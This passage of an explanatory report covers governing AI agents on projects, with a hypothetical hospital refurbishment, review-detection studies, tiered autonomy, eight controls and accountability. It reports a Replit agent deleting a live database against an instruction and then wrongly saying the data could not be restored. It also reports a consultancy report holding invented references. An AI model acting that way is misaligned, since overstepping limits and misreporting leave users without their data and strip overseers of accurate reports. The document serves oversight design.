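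Fewer review comments didn't lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were no more likely than expected to need a quick bug fix. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that the lighter review was safe, because reversals don't capture problems that emerge slowly or defects that nobody has found. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

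In public code, the effect of AI on review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the work than on AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which studied open-source projects, found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

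### What experts find when they take their time

Review can work well when the reviewer knows the subject and has time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credits to run the AI model and additional computing power for experiments. One or two of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

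The agents had done the engineering without human help, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Most of the faults were in the reasoning. One agent tested a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". A person who only compared the paper's figures with the data could have found them all correct and missed this error. Similarly, every cost in the refurbishment's progress report could be right without supporting the conclusion that the stage will finish on time.

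The human experts were better at saying which faults mattered. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults but listed the serious ones alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

Two papers are too few to give a detection rate, and since both were poor, the study can't show whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues found that a thorough review took days. Ordinary expert review is less dependable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

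### Two failures on real projects

The consultancy Deloitte wrote its A$440,000 report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations in 2025. The report assessed a government system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed fabricated references in the report, which also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

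Rudge became suspicious because the report credited a law professor at his own university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Most project managers wouldn't have known her work well enough to notice, but they could have found the problem by looking up every reference, which requires no expertise in welfare law.

The second failure involved an action by an AI agent. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He wrote in public posts that the agent deleted a live database of more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate live databases from those used for development. Lemkin's instruction had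 not removed the agent's technical ability to change the database.

The five forms of review would have had very different chances of catching these errors.

| Form of review | Deloitte's report | Replit's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every output | Yes, if someone looked up each reference and quotation | Too late, because the output was the deletion |
| Approval before action | Only if the approver checked the sources before release | Yes, if the command waited and the approver understood it |
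| Checking a sample | Probably, if the sample was large enough | Too late for a single destructive command |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Little use, since the damage came from publishing the text | Only with a delay or an automatic block |
| Audit afterwards | Yes, but after publication | Could explain the loss but not prevent it |

Sampling is a promising way to check the report. If a tenth of a long report's references are false, a random sample of twenty has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and finding one invented reference would be reason enough to check the rest. For the database, approval was the only one of the five that could reliably have come in time, but it would still have depended on the approver. Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands before they took effect and approved most of them.

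### From aircraft and software to projects

None of these studies tested project managers on a schedule or progress report with known errors, so how well the findings apply to project work is partly a matter of judgement.

Operators in control rooms and cockpits watch a process continuously and may have only minutes or seconds to respond. A project manager usually reads a report when it suits her and can phone the site if something looks strange. The half-hour limit on vigilance is therefore weak evidence of how well she reads a draft, though it would apply if the hospital asked her to watch an agent's live log. The finding that complacency grows when tasks compete for attention probably applies better to project managers, since most of them deal with several problems at once.

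In software, developers can run automatic tests and can often reverse a bad change. This may partly explain why lighter review did no obvious harm at the company that doubled its output. The hospital has no such test for whether a date suits the electricians, and it can't reverse a wasted morning. But projects have informal checks that software lacks. A contractor who gets a strange date may ring to ask about it, and the site team may notice a mistake that the manager missed. The manager can't count on these checks, because another contractor might send the crew without asking.

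The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for the refurbishment and could be too high or too low. The manager's knowledge of her project and concern for it should help her. But a wrong date looks like any other date, so it is harder to spot than Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply, since approving forty similar date changes is at least as repetitive as approving commands.

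### Ways to catch more errors

Low detection rates result partly from how organisations ask people to review, and some changes can improve them. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing its answer. The hospital's project manager could write down what she expects the stage to cost before she opens the AI's forecast. If she expects £3.2 million and the AI gives £3.1 million, she has a reason to look for a missing order. This is one of the few methods that could help with omissions, although it would take too long for forty separate dates.

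Explanations are less dependable. They can make people rely on the AI more, but the same research found that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. For a changed date, a link to the supplier's delivery note would probably help the manager more than a paragraph about why the agent moved the electricians. The labelling experiment also suggests that rejecting a change should be as easy as accepting it.

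Parasuraman and Manzey found that training doesn't prevent automation bias. Bainbridge recommended a lot of training, but she wanted operators to practise running the plant and diagnosing faults so that they kept the skills they would need. Telling project managers to be careful with AI is unlikely to do much, but having them replan a week of work by hand might help them recognise a bad plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so the first few weeks are a good time to show managers what the agent gets wrong.

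Planted errors could both train reviewers and measure how many errors they catch, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the project manager catches 14 of 20 wrong dates, her measured rate is 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The hospital should therefore tell its managers that some requests will be tests, and make sure a planted date can never reach a contractor.

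The evidence best supports asking people to review fewer things. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than errors, and most single actions are safe, so the gap doesn't measure how well people catch errors. Still, people clearly engage more with a plan than with many small requests, and the fall from 17% to 5% over a session suggests that every unnecessary request makes the next one less useful.

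On the refurbishment, the manager could review the agent's plan for the week and then approve only the few notices that would be hard to take back. She would have to accept that nobody checks the other changes before they take effect. He and colleagues recommend openly deciding in advance which work can go ahead without human review, and tracking what people no longer look at. At the company they studied, human review had fallen by 21 percentage points, but the measure of success, the number of completed pull requests, did not reflect the drop.

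## Fitting controls to each level of autonomy

A board may require human review for some AI work, but the AI may still be able to do that work unreviewed. So the project has to turn the board's decision into software settings, limits and named people.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of Dayos, a Singapore automation company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be for each type of request, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

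The answers put each type of request in one of three tiers. The lowest tier, with 60% of requests, includes password resets and access requests. The agent proposes a solution, the person who asked for help confirms it, and a reviewer later audits some of these cases. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

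Dayos treats everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw someone's access to a confidential file, but it can't recover a copy that person has already made. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so the case shows how to build tiers, but not how well they work.

The same questions give three levels of autonomy for the refurbishment. At "advise only", the AI produces a draft, list or warning, and a person decides what to do with it. At "act after approval", the AI prepares an action, which takes effect only after a named person agrees. At "act within limits", the AI acts without asking, within set boundaries. The number of steps an agent takes doesn't change its level, so one that compares invoices all night is still at "advise only".

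### Eight controls

The hospital first lists what the AI may do, may do under certain conditions and may never do, the same categories the World Economic Forum uses for an agent's actions. PeopleCert's PRINCE2 Agile paper, for teams that combine PRINCE2 with agile working, suggests keeping some tasks away from AI, including accepting finished work, deciding on exceptions and judging people's performance. An agent could warn that the stage will cost £3.2 million, but the board would still decide how to respond. The list should also cover what can start a task. In one of IMDA's cases, a private bank's agents run only when a predefined workflow triggers them.

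Data access should follow least privilege, meaning the AI gets only the data and tools it needs. IMDA adds that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and that each agent should have its own identity so that others can trace its actions. The data also has to be current. Cyber Sierra found that its agent for answering security questionnaires drew on expired documents. The company then labelled the documents with versions and expiry dates, and used software to pass only the current ones to the agent. When AI features arrive inside software a hospital already uses, the drug company MSD's sensible default is to confine them to that supplier's own system.

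Software should enforce an agent's write and spending permissions, because the agent can misread or ignore an instruction. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in another IMDA case, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the payroll transfer before each monthly run, and a secure hardware environment blocks any transfer above it. A spending limit should cover the total as well as each payment, since an agent with a £1,000 limit per order could place ten orders of £900. The cost of running the agent needs a separate cap.

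IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has asked to approve. Unusual behaviour might be choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. An approval should also have a clear scope. When an engineer at Tencent lets the company's coding agent edit files, the permission lasts for one session, and the agent has to ask again if a command looks suspicious, even if the engineer allowed similar commands before. The hospital's project manager might approve a new date for the decorators without giving the agent permission to keep rescheduling them.

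Escalation triggers are conditions under which the agent stops and refers a matter to someone. They could include missing data, a limit it is about to reach, or repeated failure. Cyber Sierra's agent, for example, stops if its answer still fails the quality checks after three attempts. The hospital also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default, which is usually safer. But if a room has flooded and nobody approves a new date for the electrical work, the electricians will still turn up, so every approver needs a deputy.

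The log should show what the agent did, what data it used and which limits applied. PeopleCert's PRINCE2 paper requires a record of the agent's alerts and the decisions people made in response. APM's article *AI safety in projects* adds that recording a sign-off is inadequate without the reasons for it. For example, "Approved, room free and contractor confirmed" is much more useful than "approved". The hospital should also keep the log where the agent's account can't edit it.

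A stop procedure needs an undo procedure. If the project manager halts the agent after ten of its forty changes, the schedule may be worse than if she had let it finish. The hospital should therefore save a copy of the schedule before every run and keep a list of any notices that go out, since somebody will have to phone the contractors who received them.

Finally, the hospital needs to set dates for reviewing the controls and decide which events will also prompt a review. APM warns that vendors don't always tell customers when they update a model. The hospital can require notice in its contract and keep a set of fifty past scheduling problems to rerun after each update. Someone also has to be responsible for this work. According to IMDA, the team that built a report-drafting tool at PwC Singapore monitors model changes and manages updates, so the tool's users don't have to.

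### Where to record the controls

PeopleCert's PRINCE2 Agile paper tells teams to state their AI use in the digital and data management approach, and its PRINCE2 paper puts alerts and decisions in the project manager's daily log. The other PRINCE2 locations in this table are suggestions. The last column shows the corresponding parts of the World Economic Forum's authorisation profile.

| Control | PRINCE2 document | World Economic Forum profile |
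|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Digital and data management approach | Identity and scope |
| Data access | Digital and data management approach | Operating context; authority |
| Write and spending permissions | Digital and data management approach, with amounts in the work package | Authority and consequential events |
| Approval points | Work package | Authority and consequential events |
| Escalation triggers | Work package, beside the tolerances | Controls and enforcement |
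| Logs | Daily log for alerts and decisions; a separate system log for the agent's actions | Controls; monitoring, incidents and change log |
| Stop and undo procedure | Digital and data management approach | Controls and enforcement |
| Scheduled re-review | Stage plan | Sign-offs and re-authorisation |

A project that follows the AI Project Governance Framework can also record this information in the AI Assistance Plan. APMG expects organisations to choose templates from the framework and adapt them to the methods they already use. A hospital that uses both PRINCE2 and the framework could therefore make the AI Assistance Plan a section of its digital and data management approach, and put all eight controls there with links to the other records. If the hospital kept two separate documents, they would soon contain conflicting rules about what the agent may do.

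APMG's *About AI Project Governance Framework* lists internal and external auditors among the framework's intended users. The plan should therefore name the software setting that enforces each limit and the person who last tested that setting. An auditor who reads only that "the agent will not change orders" can't tell whether anything prevents the agent from changing them.

### Can an agent work to a tolerance?

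PRINCE2 applies management by exception at every level, as PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by Exception* explains, so team managers work within limits too. The project manager gives a team manager a work package that sets out what to deliver and the tolerances that apply.

*Beyond Automation* (Tahayneh, 2026) applies this to agents. A project manager would give an agent a work package, and the agent would adjust schedules or resources to stay within tolerance, alerting the manager only when an exception became inevitable. The article, a post on PeopleCert's community site, is a prediction and does not describe any project that has tried this.

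The analogy is appealing because boards already understand tolerances and software can check many of them. Knowledge Train's *Exception management in PRINCE2* lists seven areas that tolerances should cover: benefits, cost, time, quality, scope, sustainability and risk. The rescheduling agent could have a time tolerance of two days per change, a cost tolerance of zero and a scope limited to decorators, plasterers and electricians. A rule against double-booked rooms would cover part of quality, and a ban on changes that affect an open ward would cover part of risk.

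Management by exception has a weakness because it relies on the delegate to forecast and report its own breach. An agent that has overlooked the £100,000 order will not detect the breach, so it cannot report it.

Human team managers can make the same mistake, but they have reputations to protect and colleagues who may question them. The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to hiring an employee, but warns that agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputational incentive. A person may delay bad news to protect her reputation. An agent has no career to protect, but its reports can still be false, as Replit's user found.

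Waiting until an exception is "inevitable" would also leave the board with fewer options than escalating early, for example if an agent kept adjusting the schedule until no adjustment worked.

Small changes can also add up. If the agent delays the plasterers by two days on each of five nights, they end up ten days late although no single change broke the two-day limit. The hospital should therefore also limit the total movement from the schedule the board approved, for instance to four days.

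The best way to address this weak point is to have other software detect breaches instead of the agent. The hospital's finance system could add up the purchase orders and alert both the project manager and project assurance when committed and forecast costs reach £3.1 million. The schedule software could block any change that exceeds the limit, whether or not the agent detects the breach. IMDA prefers such fixed software limits to instructions in a prompt. It also advises organisations to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions.

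Another agent could do some of the monitoring, but if both agents use the same model, they may miss the same things. The World Economic Forum says that no critical boundary should depend solely on AI-based oversight.

Independent monitoring still needs the right data. If a site supervisor agrees to extra work verbally and nobody raises an order, the work won't appear in the finance system either. Software limits also don't ensure that a change is sensible. The agent could stay within every limit while moving the electricians by one day, and send them into a room where the plaster is still wet. The limits reduce the damage the agent can do, but someone still has to check its work.

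### Alerts that people stop reading

Independent monitoring adds alerts, and too many can make the monitoring useless. PeopleCert's PRINCE2 paper describes "alert fatigue", in which many low-value warnings desensitise the project manager. Its example is the manager who ignored the "risk sentiment" warnings.

The PRINCE2 Agile paper describes a similar case in which the harm was more personal. A coach set up an agent to look for signs of poor collaboration in a team's messages. It sent dozens of alerts a day about "negative sentiment", mostly over ordinary technical discussions, and he muted it within two weeks. Meanwhile, a real conflict between two senior colleagues went unaddressed for three rounds of work. The failure is believable because the coach measured what software can easily count.

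Suppose the hospital's agent sends twenty alerts a day and only one matters. If each takes five minutes to check, the project manager spends 100 minutes going through them. She could instead receive an immediate alert only when the cost forecast reaches £3.1 million or a change affects the next seven days, and get everything else in one daily summary. The risk of a higher threshold is that she will hear later about a problem that grows slowly.

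PeopleCert suggests starting with a single alert, monitoring how often it fires and whether it reveals problems earlier than current practice does, and then adjusting the threshold. This is good advice because the right threshold depends on the project. The hospital should also track which alerts people open, since a muted alert offers no protection even if the log records it as sent.

### What three sets of guidance require

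The Association for Project Management, the World Economic Forum and IMDA agree on the basic controls but differ greatly in detail. Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5, discussed here, came out in May and incorporates feedback from more than sixty companies. The framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

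| Control | APM | World Economic Forum | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Defined scope | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Tasks chosen by impact and likelihood of error; set procedures where possible |
| Data access | No specific control | Data types, systems and memory | Least privilege; a separate identity for each agent |
| Write and spending permissions | No specific control | Minimum permissions, spending caps and rate limits | Restrictions built into each tool |
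| Approval points | A competent person reviews significant decisions | An approver or automatic check for each consequential event | High-stakes, irreversible, unusual or user-defined actions |
| Escalation triggers | No specific control | Slowdown triggers and escalation paths | Alerts; refusal by default if the approver is unreachable |
| Logs | Audit trail | Actions, decisions, incidents and versions | Actions traceable to a particular agent |
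| Stop and undo | Human override | Pause, withdraw access and restore the workflow | Procedures to take the agent offline |
| Re-review | Regular reviews of performance and vendor updates | Review dates and re-authorisation triggers | Set triggers for reviewing changes |

APM's short article is most useful for showing a board that agents need their own provisions. A project manager setting up an agent will need more detail. The World Economic Forum provides the fullest record of what an agent may do and who agreed to it, while IMDA has the most practical advice on enforcing limits.

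IMDA also pays the most attention to whether approval works. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because a low rejection rate or very quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent makes few errors. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a week with a 2% error rate. A perfect reviewer would reject four, and one who catches 70% of errors would reject about three. The hospital couldn't reliably distinguish these reviewers using one week's figures, so it also needs to test reviewers with planted errors.

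None of the three compares projects with and without its controls. They agree partly because they draw on the same ideas, and the World Economic Forum cites IMDA's framework, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### Controls for the refurbishment

The table applies the eight controls to the hospital's AI tasks. The amounts and limits are invented, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones.

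| AI task | Autonomy | Authority | Consequence | Form of review | Limit | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the progress report | Low: writes one draft and stops | None | Moderate: a missing order could hide a breach | Check every figure against the source records | Can't send the report | Project manager |
| Draft the late-completion clause | Low: writes one paragraph | None | High: a possible £180,000 shortfall | Full review before signing | Can't edit the contract | Sponsor, advised by a construction lawyer |
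| Compare invoices overnight | High: thousands of steps | Read cost records | Low to moderate: an inaccurate list | Check a sample against known records | Cost records only; £20 a night in running costs | Project manager, before acting on the list |
| Warn of a cost breach | High: runs continuously | Read cost records; message the project manager | High if it misses a breach | Monthly audit by project assurance | Separate finance-system alert at £3.1 million | Project manager within tolerance; board for exceptions |
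| Move dates more than a week away | High: up to forty changes a night | Edit the schedule; queue notices | Low: about £50 to correct | Check ten random changes before notices go out at 9 a.m. | Two days per change, four in total; no open wards | Board approves the limits |
| Move dates within a week | Low: waits each time | Propose a change and a notice | Moderate: about £1,000 for a wasted crew | Approval before action | Nothing takes effect without approval | Project manager or named deputy |
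| Reschedule work on the oxygen supply | None | None | Severe: possible harm to patients | People do the work and check it | No AI | Project manager and head of estates |

Rescheduling has three rows because a single set of permissions for the agent would be too strict for the decorators' work or too loose for the oxygen engineers'. The software has to check the date and type of work before deciding whether the agent can proceed, because if the agent chose which row applies, it would again be judging its own limits.

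### Moving a task up or down a level

Most tasks should start at a lower level than the hospital eventually wants. The World Economic Forum calls the requirements for expanding an agent's autonomy or authority "promotion gates". It expects the evidence to apply to a specific version and configuration of the agent, and warns that a test environment can't fully reproduce real work. To move a task from "act after approval" to "act within limits", the hospital should have:

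- enough clean checks to support an acceptable error rate, from several weeks of real work with the same model and settings
- planted errors that show the reviewer would have noticed mistakes
- proof that software blocks forbidden actions
- a successful rehearsal of the stop and undo procedure
- a measured saving in time or money.

The number of clean checks needed depends on the cost of a mistake. The earlier calculation put the cost of an approval at £5 and assumed that the reviewer catches 70% of errors. If a mistake in a decorator's date costs £50, approval is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 ÷ (0.7 × 50), or about 14%. By the rule of three, about twenty clean checks would show that the error rate is below that threshold. Since errors can affect a whole run, the hospital should still spread those checks over several weeks.

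For a notice that could waste £1,000 of a crew's time, approval stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 0.7%. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 420 checks with no errors. At five notices a day, this would take 84 working days, even if the hospital eventually discovers every error. If the stage lasts sixty working days, these notices should stay at "act after approval" throughout.

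The board could consider promotions at the end of each stage, when it already reviews performance and authorises the next stage's plan. The project manager should be able to move a task down immediately, without a meeting. She should return it to "act after approval" if:

- the vendor changes the model, or the hospital connects a new data source
- the agent attempts an action it isn't allowed to take
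- a mistake causes serious harm, or would have done so if someone hadn't caught it by chance
- the log is incomplete, or the stop control fails a test
- the work changes, for example because a ward reopens early.

After a model update, the task can return to the higher level of autonomy once the agent has passed the fifty stored problems and a short period of live checks. If the stop control has failed, the hospital should pause the agent until someone repairs the control, because approval alone isn't enough.

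A small mistake needs a more measured response. Suppose the project manager checks fifty changes a week and investigates whenever she finds two or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, she will investigate needlessly in about 9% of weeks. If the rate rises to 5%, she has about a 72% chance of noticing in any week. At 5%, approval would still cost more than it saves, so she doesn't need to demote the decorators' dates. But a sudden rise may mean the agent is using an old list of wards.

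### When controls cost more than the AI saves

Overseeing the AI can take more time than the AI saves. Suppose the project manager would need three hours a day to reschedule contractors by hand. Checking all forty of the agent's changes at six minutes each takes four hours, so she would be better off without the agent.

Under the controls in the table, she approves five near-term changes and samples ten of the others, which takes an hour and a half. The agent therefore saves her an hour and a half a day. If setting up the controls takes 24 hours and each model update requires eight hours of retesting, the agent still saves her 50 hours over a sixty-day stage with two updates. Over a twenty-day stage with one update, she would lose two hours. So the agent may not be worth using on a short project, even if it works well.

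The World Economic Forum recommends recording the expected benefit before deployment so that the organisation can compare it with the cost of governance. APMG recommends measuring that cost after deployment. The hospital should count everyone's time, because an agent that saves the project manager an hour may add an hour to the cost consultant's day.

If the controls are too expensive, the hospital should look first at approvals, because their cost rises with every action the agent takes. Permissions, spending caps and logs cost roughly the same for four hundred changes as for forty. Low-risk tasks can also go through a simpler review. IMDA describes how MSD uses a lightweight process for its least autonomous agents and keeps its more demanding reviews for the others.

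The hospital may not need an agent at all. Ordinary software could email a contractor whenever the project manager changes a date, after a short delay so she can correct a mistake. She would still have to work out the dates herself, but she wouldn't have to check an agent's reasoning or retest it after every model update.

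## Who answers for what the AI produces or does

Even if the hospital names an approver for every task, its staff can still disagree about who answers for a mistake. Suppose the agent sends the electrical contractor the wrong date and the crew loses a morning, which costs the contractor £1,000. The agent did the work of choosing the date and sending the notice. The project manager was responsible for keeping the schedule in order. The sponsor is accountable for the project, so he has to explain to the hospital's directors what went wrong and what will change. The contractor would claim the £1,000 from the hospital, because its contract is with the hospital. If the claim succeeds, the hospital is legally liable, and a court would normally order it to pay, not the sponsor or the project manager.

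When Deloitte's report turned out to contain invented references, the firm agreed to repay part of its fee, whoever or whatever had written them.

Project teams often use a RACI chart to show who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. "Responsible" usually means whoever does the work. When an AI agent does the work, the team would do better to list the person who runs the agent, because people use the chart to find out whom to ask when something goes wrong.

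### Accountability stays with people

The professional bodies broadly agree that an AI system can't be accountable. Walch, writing for PMI, argues that AI can inform decisions but people must interpret its outputs and answer for the consequences. PeopleCert's *PRINCE2 Project Management AI Practice Guide (Version 7)* leaves decisions, validation, review, approval and accountability with people. APM is less explicit. It describes an agent that reschedules resources without review as an "autonomous actor" in the project, and wants accountability to remain effective when people and machines share decisions.

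Somebody has to answer for outcomes and an AI system can't, so the person whose role covers the work is responsible. This is fair only if that person knew enough about the AI and had enough control over it.

AI can't be accountable for an outcome, for reasons that have little to do with how capable it is. Being accountable means explaining the outcome, putting it right and bearing some of the consequences. An agent can produce an explanation, though Replit's agent produced a false one. It has no money to compensate a contractor and no job to lose. Courts hold companies liable even though they aren't human beings either, but a company has assets, and directors whom a court can question. Legislators could one day make agents carry insurance, which would pay the contractor, but someone would still have to explain the mistake and change the settings. Walch points out that AI can't fully take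 into account an organisation's culture, its stakeholders or the ethics of a decision. That is a good reason to leave judgement to people, but a better system might consider these things and still be unable to answer for the outcome.

Someone should have to explain and correct every serious mistake the agent makes. The hospital doesn't look for a culprit when a storm floods the site, but it chose to use the agent, and if nobody has to explain the agent's mistakes, nobody has much reason to prevent the next one. Someone doesn't necessarily deserve blame for each mistake, though, since even a well-chosen and well-tested agent will sometimes be wrong.

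The professional bodies give the least guidance on which particular person should be accountable. PeopleCert argues that PRINCE2's roles make accountability explicit, and they largely do, since the sponsor answers for the project and the project manager for its daily running. But PRINCE2 has no standard role for the person who maintains an AI tool's settings or for a vendor that updates the model. Walch includes "Who is accountable for decisions and outcomes?" in a list of questions for organisations, and the answer needs to be more specific than "people".

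### When the accountable person has little control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it. With a conventional machine, the manufacturer answers for faults and the operator for misuse. A machine that learns can change its own rules during use, and people may be unable to inspect the new ones. The manufacturer then can't predict what the machine will do and the operator can't control it, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

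The hospital's agent fits part of this description. Its model might not learn while it runs, but nobody wrote a rule that made the agent choose 14 May, and the hospital can't inspect the model for one. The FRC notes that audit firms usually can't even obtain the data a vendor used to train its model.

However, people can predict that there will be mistakes even when they can't predict a particular one. If the hospital's checks suggest that 2% of changes are wrong, and errors are independent, a run of forty changes has about a 55% chance of including at least one error. The board knew this risk when it accepted it, so it can fairly answer for the mistakes. Matthias's argument is stronger when nobody could have known about the risk, for instance when the agent fails in a way that no test had produced.

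The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different injustice in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology. In one of her cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, an indicator light misled the operators about a valve that had stuck open, and much of the blame still fell on them. Another is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

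The project manager could easily end up in the same position. If the hospital requires her to approve forty changes a night and each takes six minutes to review, she needs four hours. In one hour, she can properly review only ten. Her name will still be in the log beside all forty, including the one with the wrong date for the electricians. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so one missed error is weak evidence that she was careless.

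Matthias worries that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an AI does, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be. An organisation can unintentionally turn the first problem into the second by never deciding who answers for the agent. Directors who need someone to hold responsible can then end up choosing the project manager because that is the name in the log.

### Delegation and the choice of autonomy

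One reply to Matthias is that managers have always answered for work they didn't do and couldn't fully predict. A sponsor answers for a contractor's faulty wiring, even if he didn't watch the installation or know what each electrician would do, because he accepted the role, approved the contractor and could have arranged an inspection.

The comparison with ordinary delegation works less well for a project manager whose director tells her to use an agent that came with the scheduling software. She didn't choose it, she can't rely on its account of its own reasoning, and the vendor may change it without telling her. An electrician who ignores the drawings answers to his employer and shares the blame with the manager, but an agent answers to nobody, so all the blame goes to the people around it. The comparison therefore justifies holding someone accountable if they had a manager's usual powers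 to choose, question, inspect and refuse, and in this case that person is the director.

A better reply is to make whoever sets the agent's level of autonomy accountable for that choice, which also deals with much of Elish's concern. The person who allowed the agent to move distant dates without asking could decide in advance, with time to study the test results and the power to say no. The project manager has neither the time nor the power when forty requests arrive at the end of the day.

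The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar view of agents that handle personal data. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects an agent's autonomy to be a "deliberate" design choice. It also suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. One of its directors said an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance.

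Sometimes, though, nobody makes the choice. A software update might switch on automatic sending, and the hospital might not notice for a month. It would help to make the sponsor answer for any setting that nobody approved, because he would then have a good reason to find out what the settings are. The person who chooses also needs honest figures about the agent's errors, and the vendor should answer for any misleading figures it supplied.

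The rule also does not excuse everyone else. A project manager who notices that the agent is using an old list of wards and tells nobody has done something wrong, regardless of who chose the settings.

The accountable person therefore depends on the hospital for enough knowledge and control. The hospital can provide both by giving her time, information and the power to refuse. If it hasn't, it should instead hold accountable the person who decided not to give her these.

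### Dividing accountability on the refurbishment

This table suggests who answers for a wrong draft and a wrong action. In the first case, the AI leaves a £100,000 order out of the progress report, so the board believes the stage will cost £3.1 million when it is heading for £3.2 million. In the second, the agent tells the electricians to come on the wrong day. The "tool owner" is the member of the hospital's staff who looks after the AI's settings, accounts and tests. The suggested division doesn't come from any of the project management methods.

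| Role | Wrong draft: the report omits an order | Wrong action: the agent sends a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Answers to the hospital for the project, and for giving the project manager time to check | Answers, with the board, for letting the agent act without approval |
| Project manager | Answers for the report, because she issued it | Answers for sampling the agent's changes, approving the near-term ones and correcting the mistake |
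| Tool owner | Answers if the AI couldn't read the order because of an incomplete data connection | Answers if the permissions, log or stop control didn't work |
| Vendor | Answers, under its contract, for faults and for changes it didn't disclose | The same, including any software limit that failed |
| Project assurance | Answers for whether it compared the forecast with an independent source | Answers for whether it tested the controls, but not for a single notice |

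The project manager is mostly responsible for the draft, because she could compare it with the purchase orders and nothing reached the board until she sent it. The hospital can fairly expect her to have made that comparison if she had the orders and enough time. If the order was missing from the purchase records too, she has a much better excuse, and the hospital should ask who failed to raise the order.

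For the wrong date, it matters how the notice went out:

- If the date was more than a week away and the change was within the agreed limits, the board had accepted that nobody might look at it. The board answers for taking that risk, and the project manager answers for phoning the electricians once she finds out.
- If the date was less than a week away, the notice needed the project manager's approval. She answers for giving it, provided she had time to check and could see who else was working in the room.
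- If software should have blocked the change and didn't, the tool owner answers for not having tested the block, and the vendor may have to answer for the fault.

One person should still be accountable for the whole, because otherwise everyone involved could blame someone else for a mistake. In PRINCE2 that person is the sponsor. The sponsor can ask the tool owner for an explanation, but must still explain the mistake to the directors himself.

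This internal division doesn't bind the contractor. If the electricians came on the day in the hospital's notice, the hospital is unlikely to escape their claim by showing that software wrote the notice. It might recover the money from the software vendor, but that depends on their contract, and vendors often limit what they will pay. The hospital should read those terms before it lets an agent send anything.

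A contract's labels for each party may not settle who is responsible either. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports the ICO's view that a company's duties under data protection law depend on its actual role in processing the data, not on contractual labels alone.

### How auditors divide the work

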